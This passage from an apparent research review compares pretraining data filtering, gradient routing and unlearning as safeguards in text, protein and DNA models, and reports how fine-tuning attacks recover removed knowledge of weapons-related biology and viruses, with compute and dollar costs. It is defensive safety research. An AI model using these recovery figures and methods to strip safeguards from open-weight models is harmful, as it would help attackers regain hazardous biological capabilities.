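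Their theoretical argument is stronger. The data-processing inequality limits what a model's weights can contain, but it doesn't limit how fast the model can learn. Rosati and colleagues give a tiny example. A model receives an input $X$ that is either $1$ or $-1$, outputs $aX$, and should output $X$ itself. It starts with $a=0$, so its output is always zero and carries no information about the right answer. The squared-error loss is

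$$\mathcal{L}(a)=\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2,$$

whose slope at $a=0$ is $-1$. One step of gradient descent with step size 1 sets $a=1$, and the model is perfect. It knew nothing about the task, but everything except one number was already in place.

A filtered language model with good general knowledge of biology could be in a similar position. Conversion also changes how a model responds to training. A filtered autoregressive model and the diffusion model made from it could both lack the knowledge but acquire it at very different rates, so the first model's relearning speed may be a poor predictor of the second's.

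### Facts supplied in the prompt

Filtering removes a model's knowledge of a subject but not its ability to read about it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues used the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. The questions were meant to be ones that experts could answer without help and non-experts could answer easily by reading the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A user could therefore get around the filter by giving such a model a search tool, though the same user could also read the documents directly.

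Circuit breaking did prevent the models from using the abstracts, because it disrupts how they process any text on the subject. Combining it with filtering protected the models against several attacks better than either method did alone. But no combination held up when an attacker fine-tuned the model on the subject and then supplied the abstract with the questions.

This ability can be an advantage for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive papers only for trusted users.

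Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on text without toxic and harmful material. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests than its unfiltered counterpart, and sample exchanges in the prompt misled it more easily. Their explanation is that a scientific fact is precise and comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any special information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes broad domains of knowledge, where filtering seems more effective, from narrower behaviours.

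### Filtering single tokens

A document filter must keep or remove a whole document, even if only a few sentences are relevant. Rathi and Radford measured how poorly this works for medicine, which they used as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. In their corpus of educational web pages, only 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, and medical tokens made up more than a tenth of the text in 37% of documents. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents for removal. About half the tokens in those documents were not medical, and many medical passages remained in the rest of the corpus.

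They therefore also filtered individual tokens, in two ways. Take the sentence "The baker took penicillin for strep throat and reopened her shop on Monday." With loss masking, the model still reads the whole sentence, but training ignores its predictions of "penicillin for strep throat". Using the notation from earlier, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L} m_i\,\log p_\theta\left(x^i\mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1}\right)\right],$$

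where $m_i$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model never practises producing "penicillin", but it does learn to use the word as a clue to what comes next. Token removal closes this gap by also replacing each medical token with a placeholder, at the price of a less coherent sentence.

A developer could put the same factors $m_i$ into the masked-diffusion loss, but loss masking would probably be leakier there, because a medical word would help predict the ordinary words before it as well as those after it. Token removal avoids this problem for both kinds of model.

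Labelling every token in a corpus requires a classifier that takes little compute to run. Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, many with a recognizable meaning. They used 600 features related to medicine to label a sample of documents, then trained a small bidirectional classifier on the labels. Filtering became much less effective when they flipped some of the classifier's labels at random. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it also removes more harmless text, so the model has to be larger to learn the permitted subjects equally well.

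They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the original and filtered corpora, and expressed the effect as a compute slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{\text{compute used to train the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss}}.$$

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. Training tokens grew in proportion to parameters, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 therefore makes the 1.8-billion-parameter model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and a slowdown of 7,000 makes it about as good as one with 22 million. The smallest model in the main series had 61 million parameters, so the larger slowdown figure seems to have been calculated by extending the trend line.

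Question-answering tests gave similar results. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical examinations, with no noticeable loss in science outside biology or in non-scientific subjects. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with loss masking answered that the causes were bullying, peer pressure and social media. Filtering also had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging for their developers. However, Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn from the few examples that the filter misses.

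Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others, which tests the objection that a filtered model may need to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. The token-removal model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model generalized poorly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that a model can easily tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, but that this wouldn't help it separate one unfamiliar subject from another.

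Filtering has to start early, because delaying it until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. A developer who converts an unfiltered model and filters only the conversion text would start filtering far later than that.

### Why the estimates of durability differ

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their models on medical research articles from the PubMed database and counted how many tokens each needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such articles. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, loss masking took 3 times as many, and token removal took 13 times as many. The 1.5-fold figure is hard to reconcile with the claim by O'Brien and colleagues that filtering documents is more than ten times as durable as safeguards added after training.

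In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the medical experiment with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters. In their largest models, undoing token removal took 2.16 times as many tokens as undoing document filtering. Undoing RMU took 1.47 times as many, but they had applied it to an already filtered model, so this figure measures what RMU adds to filtering, not how the two compare.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford | Glarou and Jaggi |
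|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Biology related to weapons | Medicine | Medicine |
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.8 billion | 1.03 billion |
| Document filter | Keyword list that catches nearly everything relevant | Classifier that balances misses against false alarms | Classifier that removes 20% of tokens |
| Compared with | Circuit breaking | RMU | RMU on top of filtering |
| Measure | Accuracy on questions during a test of fixed length | Tokens needed to match the unfiltered model's loss | Tokens needed to match the unfiltered model's loss |

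The choice of baseline probably explains little of the difference between the two main studies, because both picked a method that had done well in the same earlier comparison of tampering attacks. The filters differ more. The keyword list used by O'Brien and colleagues removed more irrelevant documents than relevant ones, but it missed very little. The classifier used by Rathi and Radford left medical passages throughout the corpus. Medicine is also a much broader subject than weapons-related biology, and it overlaps with the general biology that they wanted to keep.

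Judging only by the size of the numbers, I think the measures matter most. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, only 100,000 PubMed tokens were needed to undo document filtering.

That is less text than an average book, which could not teach everything in the billions of tokens that the filter removed. The model must have caught up mainly by learning how medical articles are written and by drawing on related knowledge it already had. Two models can therefore reach the same loss long before they have the same knowledge. Document filtering looks weak when measured by loss because models relearn style and vocabulary quickly. Token removal does better, presumably because it also removes medical vocabulary from the documents that remain.

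Model size may also matter. The advantage of token removal over document filtering rose from 1.26 to 2.16 when Glarou and Jaggi increased model size from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that larger protein models also take more computing to restore. None of the three studies varied the filter, the subject and the measure separately, so they don't show how much each contributes. Filtering outperformed the post-training methods in both main studies, but the "ten times as durable" figure comes from one filter and one test.

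### Training against the removed text

Glarou and Jaggi's main proposal uses the documents that the filter removes. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent, which raises the loss, on the most strongly medical of these documents. At 1.03 billion parameters, the resulting model needed 2.09 million PubMed tokens to match the unfiltered one, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. At 113 million parameters, it needed only three times as many. The method slightly worsened the models' performance in biology, and each result comes from a single pretraining run. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the model had trained on, and fine-tuning eventually undid the effects of every method in the study.

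O'Brien and colleagues had tried something similar with less success. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite biology papers to make their technical content false, then added the results to the last stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous subject. They suspect the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. Gradient ascent avoids that problem because it never rewards the model for producing text on the subject.

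### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filtering produces only a model without the sensitive knowledge. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, can produce one model with the knowledge and one without it from a single training run. The model trains on all the text, but text on the sensitive subject updates only a designated part of the network, which the developer can later delete. In principle, this could also work despite labelling errors, because an unlabelled sensitive document may still draw mainly on the part of the network that handles its subject.

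*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) introduced SGTM, a variant of gradient routing, and tested it by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. For the same amount of forgetting, SGTM kept more general knowledge than earlier versions of gradient routing, which did about as well as a weak data filter but needed more computing. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a related method, GRAM, which gives each sensitive subject its own module. An 800-million-parameter model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Across models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching modules off had nearly the same effect as filtering the data.

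*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. When the training process detects an unintended behaviour, it updates only a removable set of added weights. This may help where filtering works poorly, since the behaviour doesn't have to appear in any set of documents.

A developer who plans to convert such a model would be safer deleting the removable part first, because ordinary conversion training updates the whole network and could spread knowledge from that part into the rest. The result should then behave like a filtered model, to the extent that the routing confined the knowledge to the removable part.

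### What developers disclose

Anyone who converts a published model inherits the effects of its training data, usually without being able to inspect that data. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how they did it, how much they removed, or how they tested the result. OpenAI's safety report on its open-weight gpt-oss models described extensive fine-tuning attacks but didn't give the number of examples or steps.

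The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is only a little more specific. It reports that the developers removed duplicates, sexual content and unnecessary personal data before pretraining, and that they are leaving filters for individual harms to future training runs. Its account of the filtering doesn't give the share of text removed.

O'Brien and colleagues disclosed far more about their own open-weight models. They published the filtering code, the share of documents removed at each stage, a sample of the keywords, and both the filtered and unfiltered models. They withheld only the removed documents, as a precaution. Researchers could convert both models on the same text and compare the results. With most other open-weight models, they would have no unfiltered version for comparison and no reliable record of what the original corpus left out.

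## Filtering in protein and DNA models

Both main filtering studies on text used autoregressive transformers. Some protein and DNA models have other objectives or architectures, and their developers often leave viral sequences out of the training data in case someone uses the model to design a dangerous virus. Researchers can use these models to study filtering beyond autoregressive text models, although they learn statistical patterns in molecules rather than facts stated in sentences.

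### ESM-2, ESM3-open and Evo 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters from an alphabet of 20. ESM-2 is a transformer with bidirectional attention that treats each letter as a token. For each protein, the training algorithm picks 15% of the positions, masks most of them, and trains the model to predict the original letters from the rest of the chain. LLaDA learns in much the same way, but its mask ratio varies. The training data for the public ESM-2 models included viral proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models of the same design from scratch, with and without viral proteins.

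ESM3-open is the public version of ESM3, a newer protein model that generates proteins by filling in masks and trains with varying mask ratios, as LLaDA does. According to the ESM3 paper by Hayes and colleagues, as quoted in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), the developers removed sequences unique to viruses from the training data, as well as viral and non-viral sequences on the US list of select agents and toxins. They also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins. Maiwald and colleagues report that, in the ESM3 paper, filtering made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins. They knew of no test of how well the filtering holds up against fine-tuning.

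Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute, models DNA, which has a four-letter alphabet. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports a training set of 9 trillion letters. The model is autoregressive, but most of its layers use convolution instead of attention. Convolution combines each position with earlier ones mainly according to their distance, whereas attention compares the contents of the positions. Arc Institute's launch announcement, *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, refers to a companion paper on this "convolutional multi-hybrid" design. The developers excluded from the training set the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei, including animals, plants and fungi), but kept those of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

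### Six nested sets of proteins

Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. They defined six sets of proteins, or tiers, each of which contains all the ones below it in this table:

| Tier | Contents | Share of the training sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 4.77% |
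| 1 | All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| 2 | Proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | 0.26% |
| 3 | Proteins of viruses that infect humans | 0.11% |
| 4 | Proteins of human viruses on biosecurity control lists | Used only in testing |
| 5 | Proteins of influenza A | Used only in testing |

At every size they trained an unfiltered model and models with tiers 0, 1, 2 and 3 filtered out, but they skipped tiers 2 and 3 at 3 billion parameters. Public databases record which organism each protein comes from, so these filters should miss much less than a keyword list does. Some cellular proteins resemble viral ones, and a model could learn about a viral protein from a similar cellular one. The tier-0 filter therefore also removes proteins that match a viral protein at 30% or more of their positions.

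The team tested each model in three ways. To measure language modelling, they masked one amino acid at a time in proteins held out from training and averaged the loss, in nats. An increase of 0.1 nats means the model typically assigns about 10% less probability to the true amino acid.

The second test was predicting the effects of mutations. If a mutation replaces amino acid $a$ with $b$ at position $i$, the model's score is

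$$s(a\to b)=\log p_\theta\left(b\mid x^{(i)}\right)-\log p_\theta\left(a\mid x^{(i)}\right),$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the protein with position $i$ masked. A model that gives the original amino acid a probability of 40% and the mutant 2% assigns a score of about −3, which amounts to predicting that the mutation is harmful. Maiwald and colleagues compared the ranking of mutations by score with rankings from laboratory experiments. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

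Finally, the team tested how well the model's attention patterns could be used to predict which amino acids, though far apart in the chain, touch once the protein folds. They fitted a simple classifier to these patterns, using 20 non-viral proteins, and measured its precision on viral and non-viral proteins.

### Larger models lose more

The table compares models trained without viral proteins (tier 1) with unfiltered models of the same size. All three measures refer to viral proteins.

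| Parameters | Increase in loss (nats) | Change in mutation correlation | Change in contact precision (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | No material loss |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | No material loss |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.58 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.70 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.80 |

The changes in mutation correlation were statistically significant only for the two largest models. At every size, the filtered model's loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's.

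Filtering has a larger effect on larger models because unfiltered models improve faster on viral proteins than filtered ones as they grow. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's mutation correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071. On non-viral proteins the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. The filtered models improved on viral proteins without training on any, which fits the theoretical prediction that larger models infer more about a removed subject from permitted data.

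The tier-0 models provide more direct evidence of such inference. Also removing the viral proteins' non-viral relatives raised the loss on viral proteins by less than 0.001 nats in the two smallest models, but by 0.036 nats at 650 million parameters and 0.086 nats at 3 billion. The largest model had evidently learned a good deal about viral proteins from their relatives. Removing only the viral proteins therefore leaves more usable information for a large model than for a small one.

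Longer training also increased the effect. At 650 million parameters, the gap in loss between the tier-0 and unfiltered models grew from 0.058 nats at 25,000 training steps to 0.147 nats at 150,000. The original ESM-2 models trained for 500,000 steps, so filtering may affect a fully trained model more than these results show. Each result comes from a single training run.

### A loss concentrated in retroviruses

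Most of the effect came from one family, the retroviruses, which includes HIV. In the 3-billion-parameter model without viral proteins, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the total increase in loss but made up only 926 of the 5,161 viral test proteins. That is an average increase of roughly 0.75 nats per retroviral protein and 0.05 per other viral protein. In the mutation test, the correlation also fell by 0.342 on the six retroviral experiments, and retroviruses were the only family for which the team could be confident of any decline.

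Maiwald and colleagues attribute this to how well the unfiltered model predicted retroviral proteins. Its loss on retroviruses was 1.05 nats, against 1.64 for the next best family, so filtering could remove more ability. At 650 million parameters, filtering raised the loss by only 0.070 nats on the listed pathogens and 0.008 on influenza A. These small changes are not evidence that filtering fails for such viruses, because ESM-2 is weak on viral proteins compared with other protein models, and filtering can't remove an ability the model would never have acquired. For the same reason, the averages are weak evidence of how much ability a better protein model would lose.

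Narrower filters that removed only the viruses that infect humans or eukaryotes made the 650-million-parameter model worse mainly on the removed families. A developer can therefore target particular families without much harm to the model's performance on the rest, but has to know in advance which ones matter.

### Recovery for less than $80

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed viral proteins and counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. They measured the computation this took in exaFLOPs (each $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations) and converted it to dollars by assuming that an Nvidia H100 processor costs $4 an hour and runs at 34% of its maximum speed. The table gives the results for the tier-0 models on language modelling. The token counts follow from the team's formula for computation.

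| Parameters | Computation (exaFLOPs) | Cost | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 | Up to 0.13 billion | Up to 0.04% |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 | 0.26–0.39 billion | 0.08–0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% |

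The ranges reflect how often the team tested the models during fine-tuning. By the same formula, pretraining the largest model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, or $19,000, so undoing the filter took less than half a percent of the pretraining compute. Recovering the model's ability to predict mutations took less, between 4.8 and 7.1 exaFLOPs.

These figures are for phages and unclassified viruses, on which the models were slow to recover. At 650 million parameters, the loss on proteins from human-infecting viruses had returned to the unfiltered level by the first test, even though filtering had raised it the most. The size of the initial gap is therefore a poor predictor of how hard it is to close.

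Recovery slightly raised the loss on non-viral proteins, by 0.011 to 0.026 nats at 650 million parameters. Otherwise the recovered model behaved much like one trained on unfiltered data. After both were fine-tuned at 3 billion parameters on laboratory measurements of mutations, their final correlations on viral proteins differed by no more than 0.001.

In another experiment, more relevant to conversion, the team fine-tuned the tier-0 model on measurements from non-viral proteins only. Its mutation correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model gained about 0.048 from the same training, so roughly two-thirds of the improvement probably came from learning the task. A filtered model might similarly improve on a hazardous subject during conversion without regaining what the filter removed.

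### Fine-tuning Evo 2

Two teams tried to restore what the filter had kept out of Evo 2. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and applied it to the 7-billion-parameter version. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is 1 for a perfect model and 4 for one that guesses at random among the four DNA letters.

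In two experiments, they fine-tuned the model on viruses from one genus but held back one species. Within 50 steps, which took 0.72 hours of H100 time, perplexity on the held-back species fell to about the level of harmless DNA from the original training set. Species of the same genus often have very similar genomes, so this is a fairly easy form of generalization. Transfer between genera was much weaker. In one virus family, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity on a held-back genus by about 20%, but it was still higher than on the harmless DNA. In another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. ESM-2 also depended heavily on training data from the particular viral family, despite its different objective and architecture.

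Fine-tuning for 2,000 steps on a broader set of viruses raised the average mutation correlation from 0.034 to 0.164. This took 28.9 H100-hours, or about $116 at the price Maiwald and colleagues assume. The improved score was similar to that of ESM-2, which had trained on viral proteins, but it is still a weak correlation. Wei and colleagues say that the model's abilities are limited and not readily exploitable.

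Black and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 harmful human viruses and, as a control, another on bacteriophages. On 12 human viruses that neither copy had trained on, the median perplexity was 3.83 for the released model, 3.73 for the phage-trained copy and 3.55 for the virus-trained copy. The released model was hardly better than guessing, and more than a third of the improvement also appeared in the phage-trained copy. The team had shortened the stretch of DNA that the model could process at once, which may have damaged the model, so any further training might have helped repair it. The difference between the two fine-tuned copies was not statistically significant.

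The virus-trained copy did show some ability that the other copy lacked. Black and colleagues tested whether the models could recognize mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 escape antibodies, though none of the models had trained on its genome. They measured the probability that a model would rank a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen other mutation. The virus-trained copy scored 0.59, while the other two models did no better than chance (0.5). A specialized tool scored 0.8.

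### No unfiltered Evo 2

No version of Evo 2 has been trained in the same way on a corpus that includes the excluded viruses, so neither team could measure how much the filter had removed. The released model's high perplexity on human viruses could partly reflect how hard their genomes are to predict. It's also unclear how much of the loss fine-tuning reversed. An unfiltered Evo 2 might have had a mutation correlation of 0.1, in which case fine-tuning more than made up for the filter, or 0.4, in which case most of the loss remained.

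ESM-2 is a poor substitute for the unfiltered twin because it works on proteins, has a different architecture and training objective, and is weak on viruses even without a filter. Comparing it with Evo 2 shows that fine-tuning can bring a filtered DNA model up to the level of one unfiltered protein model, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning restores everything the filter kept out. Even if a fine-tuned model beat its twin, that would not prove the filter useless, since the same fine-tuning might have improved the twin too.

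### What linear probes found

Wei and colleagues also looked for viral knowledge in Evo 2 without fine-tuning it. They used linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's activations, fitted to predict a known quantity. A probe fitted to 5,600 measured mutations in viral proteins and tested on 148,505 others reached a correlation of 0.159, about as high as fine-tuning had achieved. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a text model, reached about 0.10. They then fitted probes to predict how lethal strains of influenza A are in mice, training on 37 strains and testing on 332. The best correlation was 0.46 for Evo 2 and about 0.26 for Llama.

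Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 probably acquired harmful knowledge in pretraining despite the filter. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a post about the study, similarly describes such knowledge as persisting in the model's hidden layers. The Llama results suggest another explanation for part of the effect. Llama had no training in genomics, so its scores show how much a probe can learn from the labelled examples when the activations merely distinguish the sequences. Evo 2's advantage over Llama could come from general knowledge of genes, since a mutation that ruins a bacterial protein may ruin a viral one for the same reason. In that case, the advantage would reflect generalization from permitted data rather than a failure to remove what the filter targeted.

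Permitted genomes also contain viral material. Remnants of ancient retroviruses make up about 8% of human DNA, and a filter that removes viral genomes leaves them in place. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ViroBench*, tested 66 DNA and RNA models by training a small classifier on each model's activations. One of them, AIDO.DNA-7B, had trained on no viral genomes but scored 69.9 out of 100 at placing viruses from unfamiliar genera in the right groups. The team attributes this to viral remnants in host genomes. However, a simple recurrent network with no pretraining scored 66.1 after learning from the same labelled examples. Most of AIDO.DNA-7B's score therefore needn't come from pretraining. Wei and colleagues could have included a similar baseline, such as a probe on an Evo 2 with random weights.

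### Whether the cost of recovery grows with size

Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share of their pretraining compute to recover from filtering, whereas Rathi and Radford found that larger text models needed a smaller share. Larger models improve faster with each step of fine-tuning, so Maiwald and colleagues had expected them to recover from fewer tokens. But filtering also leaves larger models further behind their unfiltered counterparts, and this outweighed the faster learning.

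Much of the disagreement may arise because each team measured recovery as a share of pretraining tokens but set the number of those tokens differently. Rathi and Radford increased it in proportion to model size, so their largest model trained on about 30 times as many tokens as their smallest. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on 315 billion tokens. If recovery took ten times as many tokens in the largest model as in the smallest, the share would rise tenfold with a fixed number of pretraining tokens, but fall by two-thirds if that number grew thirtyfold.

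The ESM-2 results are compatible with this explanation. The 650-million-parameter model is 4.3 times as large as the 150-million-parameter one and needed between 2.3 and 4 times as many tokens to recover. If the pretraining budget had been proportional to model size and the recovery figures had stayed the same, recovery would have taken a slightly smaller share of the budget for the larger model. But the recovery figures might have changed, because a smaller budget would also have changed the gap that fine-tuning had to close.

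The evidence for a rising share is also weaker at the largest model sizes. On language modelling, the ranges of tokens needed to restore the 650-million-parameter and 3-billion-parameter models overlap, so restoring the larger model may take more compute simply because it uses more compute per token. The mutation test does suggest that the largest model needed more tokens.

Someone trying to undo a filter cares more about the total compute required than about its share of pretraining compute. If the number of pretraining tokens grows in proportion to model size, a model ten times as large takes about 100 times as much compute to train. Recovery would then take more compute in total unless its share fell by a factor of about 100 or more. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the compute required could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but their largest model is small by the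 standards of commercial language models.

### Comparison with text models

| Model | Objective and architecture | Effect of filtering | Fine-tuning on the removed subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' text models | Next token; transformer | WMDP biology score falls from 52.8% to 39.9% | More durable than circuit breaking over 10,000 steps |
| Rathi and Radford's text models | Next token; transformer | Medical examination scores fall to near chance | Document filtering takes 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU; token removal takes 13 times as many |
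| ESM-2 | Masked positions; transformer | Viral mutation correlation falls by 0.124 at 3 billion parameters | Average performance recovers for under $80 |
| ESM3-open | Masked positions; transformer | Viral mutation prediction gets much worse | Not tested |
| Evo 2 | Next letter; mostly convolutional | Unknown without an unfiltered twin | Fast recovery within a genus; weak transfer between genera |

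Filtering weakened the targeted ability in every model for which researchers reported a comparison, under both next-token and masked training. Two groups judged its durability by different standards. O'Brien and colleagues call their filtered models tamper-resistant compared with models given safeguards after training, while Maiwald and colleagues judged by the cost in dollars and say that filtering is not durable in theirs. Nobody has applied an unlearning method to these ESM-2 models, so filtering might be more durable than unlearning there too.

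In absolute terms, the text and protein models were fine-tuned with similar amounts of compute. The heaviest test by O'Brien and colleagues took about 13 exaFLOPs, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Recovery in the largest ESM-2 model took slightly more. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable data could undo the text filter for less than $100. They treat the reported 17 hours on two H200 processors as the total for four fine-tuning runs, so one run takes about 10 processor-hours and costs $50 at $5 an hour. If the 17 hours were for a single run, it would cost $170.

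That estimate is for the full 10,000 steps, which Maiwald and colleagues take to be the most needed for recovery. Data may cost more, since O'Brien and colleagues think assembling suitable text could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Viral sequences are mostly in public databases, so this expense doesn't protect the filter on a protein model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that when the weights are open and the data are public, filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them. It adds that fine-tuning has historically taken time and skill, which the dollar figures don't include.

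### Why architecture can't be separated from the data

The easy recovery in ESM-2 can't be attributed to masked training, because the text and protein studies differ in too many other ways. The ESM-2 filter followed database labels, while the text filters relied on keywords or classifiers. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned on the same proteins they had removed, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used a separate collection of papers. The ESM-2 tests measure how well the model has learned statistical patterns that many related proteins share, while a question about virology may depend on a fact that appears in only a few documents. Evo 2 uses a third kind of data and a third architecture, and it has no unfiltered version for comparison.

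Ye and colleagues came closer to isolating architecture, though they added viral data instead of removing it. They built a small corpus from human, multi-species and viral DNA, and used it to train models of three designs whose original versions had seen no viruses. The table gives scores for placing viruses from unfamiliar genera in the right groups:

| Design | Original model | Trained on the new corpus |
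|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA, convolutional | 18.1 | 51.0 |
| DNABERT-2, a masked transformer | 35.6 | 53.7 |
| Caduceus, a bidirectional state-space model | 33.6 | 58.4 |

All three models improved, which suggests that access to viral data matters across very different architectures. But only about a third of the sequences in the new corpus were viral, so the other sequences may have contributed to the gains. The experiment also doesn't show how quickly filtered models of each design would relearn the subject.

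A cleaner test would be to train an autoregressive version of ESM-2 on the same filtered and unfiltered proteins, changing only the objective and the attention pattern. At 650 million parameters, where the effect of filtering is already clear, each training run would cost about $4,600 at the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume. They withheld their models to limit misuse, so another team would also have to repeat the two masked runs, bringing the total for four runs to about $18,000.

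## Relearning tests on unlearned models

Unlearning may leave knowledge in a model's weights that fine-tuning only has to make usable again, whereas a model trained on filtered data has to learn the removed subject. Researchers have tested this on autoregressive transformers since 2024, without changing the architecture or training loss.

Lynch and colleagues proposed eight tests of unlearning, and Hu and colleagues studied fine-tuning attacks meant to recover what a model had unlearned. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites both for the finding that models can relearn forgotten material from small fragments of it. In their 2025 paper on random perturbations, Dang and colleagues list two studies of fine-tuning on unrelated data, one by Łucki and colleagues and one by Doshi and Stickland. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on some of the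 forgotten facts and found that the models recovered others too. Their result is hard to explain as new learning, because the recovered facts were not in the fine-tuning data.

### Three kinds of relearning test

Suppose a developer has made a model unlearn 20 of *TOFU*'s invented authors, including Hsiao. In a full relearning test, a researcher fine-tunes the model on facts about all 20 and then asks it about them. If the model answers that Hsiao's father was a civil engineer, it may have recovered the fact from its weights or learned it again from the fine-tuning data, so this test needs an oracle for comparison.

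In a held-out test, the researcher fine-tunes the model on 19 of the authors and asks about Hsiao. Let $A$ stand for the facts used in fine-tuning, $B$ for the held-out facts, $\theta$ for the unlearned weights and $\theta'$ for the weights after fine-tuning. The data-processing inequality and the chain rule for mutual information give

$$I(B;\theta')\le I(B;\theta,A)=I(B;A)+I(B;\theta\mid A).$$

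If the two sets of facts are independent, $I(B;A)$ is zero, and anything the fine-tuned model knows about Hsiao must have come from the unlearned weights. Facts about invented authors meet this condition better than facts from real science, where a paper on one virus often contains hints about another. Accuracy can also rise because the model gets better at multiple-choice questions. Giving an oracle the same fine-tuning would show how much of the gain to discount.

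The third option is harmless fine-tuning. The researcher trains the model on something unrelated, such as Wikipedia articles, and then asks it about the forgotten authors. As with a held-out test, if the knowledge returns, it must have been in the weights. But if it doesn't return, the result is hard to interpret, because unrelated text may never activate whatever suppresses the knowledge. A held-out test acts on the suppression directly, so a negative result there is better evidence that the knowledge is gone.

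### Fifty documents from the forget set

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, ran a full relearning test on 11 unlearning methods and four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned every unlearned model for five passes on 50 documents from the WMDP forget set. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B before and after this fine-tuning. "General" refers to the parts of MMLU not close to the forgotten subjects.

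| Unlearning method | Biology | Cybersecurity | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.8% | 44.2% | 65.7% |
| RMU | 32.9% → 69.4% | 25.9% → 44.1% | 64.7% → 64.6% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% → 68.7% | 25.6% → 44.2% | 61.4% → 64.6% |
| NPO | 52.9% → 69.4% | 27.6% → 42.9% | 62.9% → 64.7% |
| SimNPO | 50.2% → 69.7% | 27.3% → 42.5% | 60.8% → 65.1% |
| DPO | 64.1% → 69.8% | 39.3% → 45.3% | 64.1% → 65.7% |
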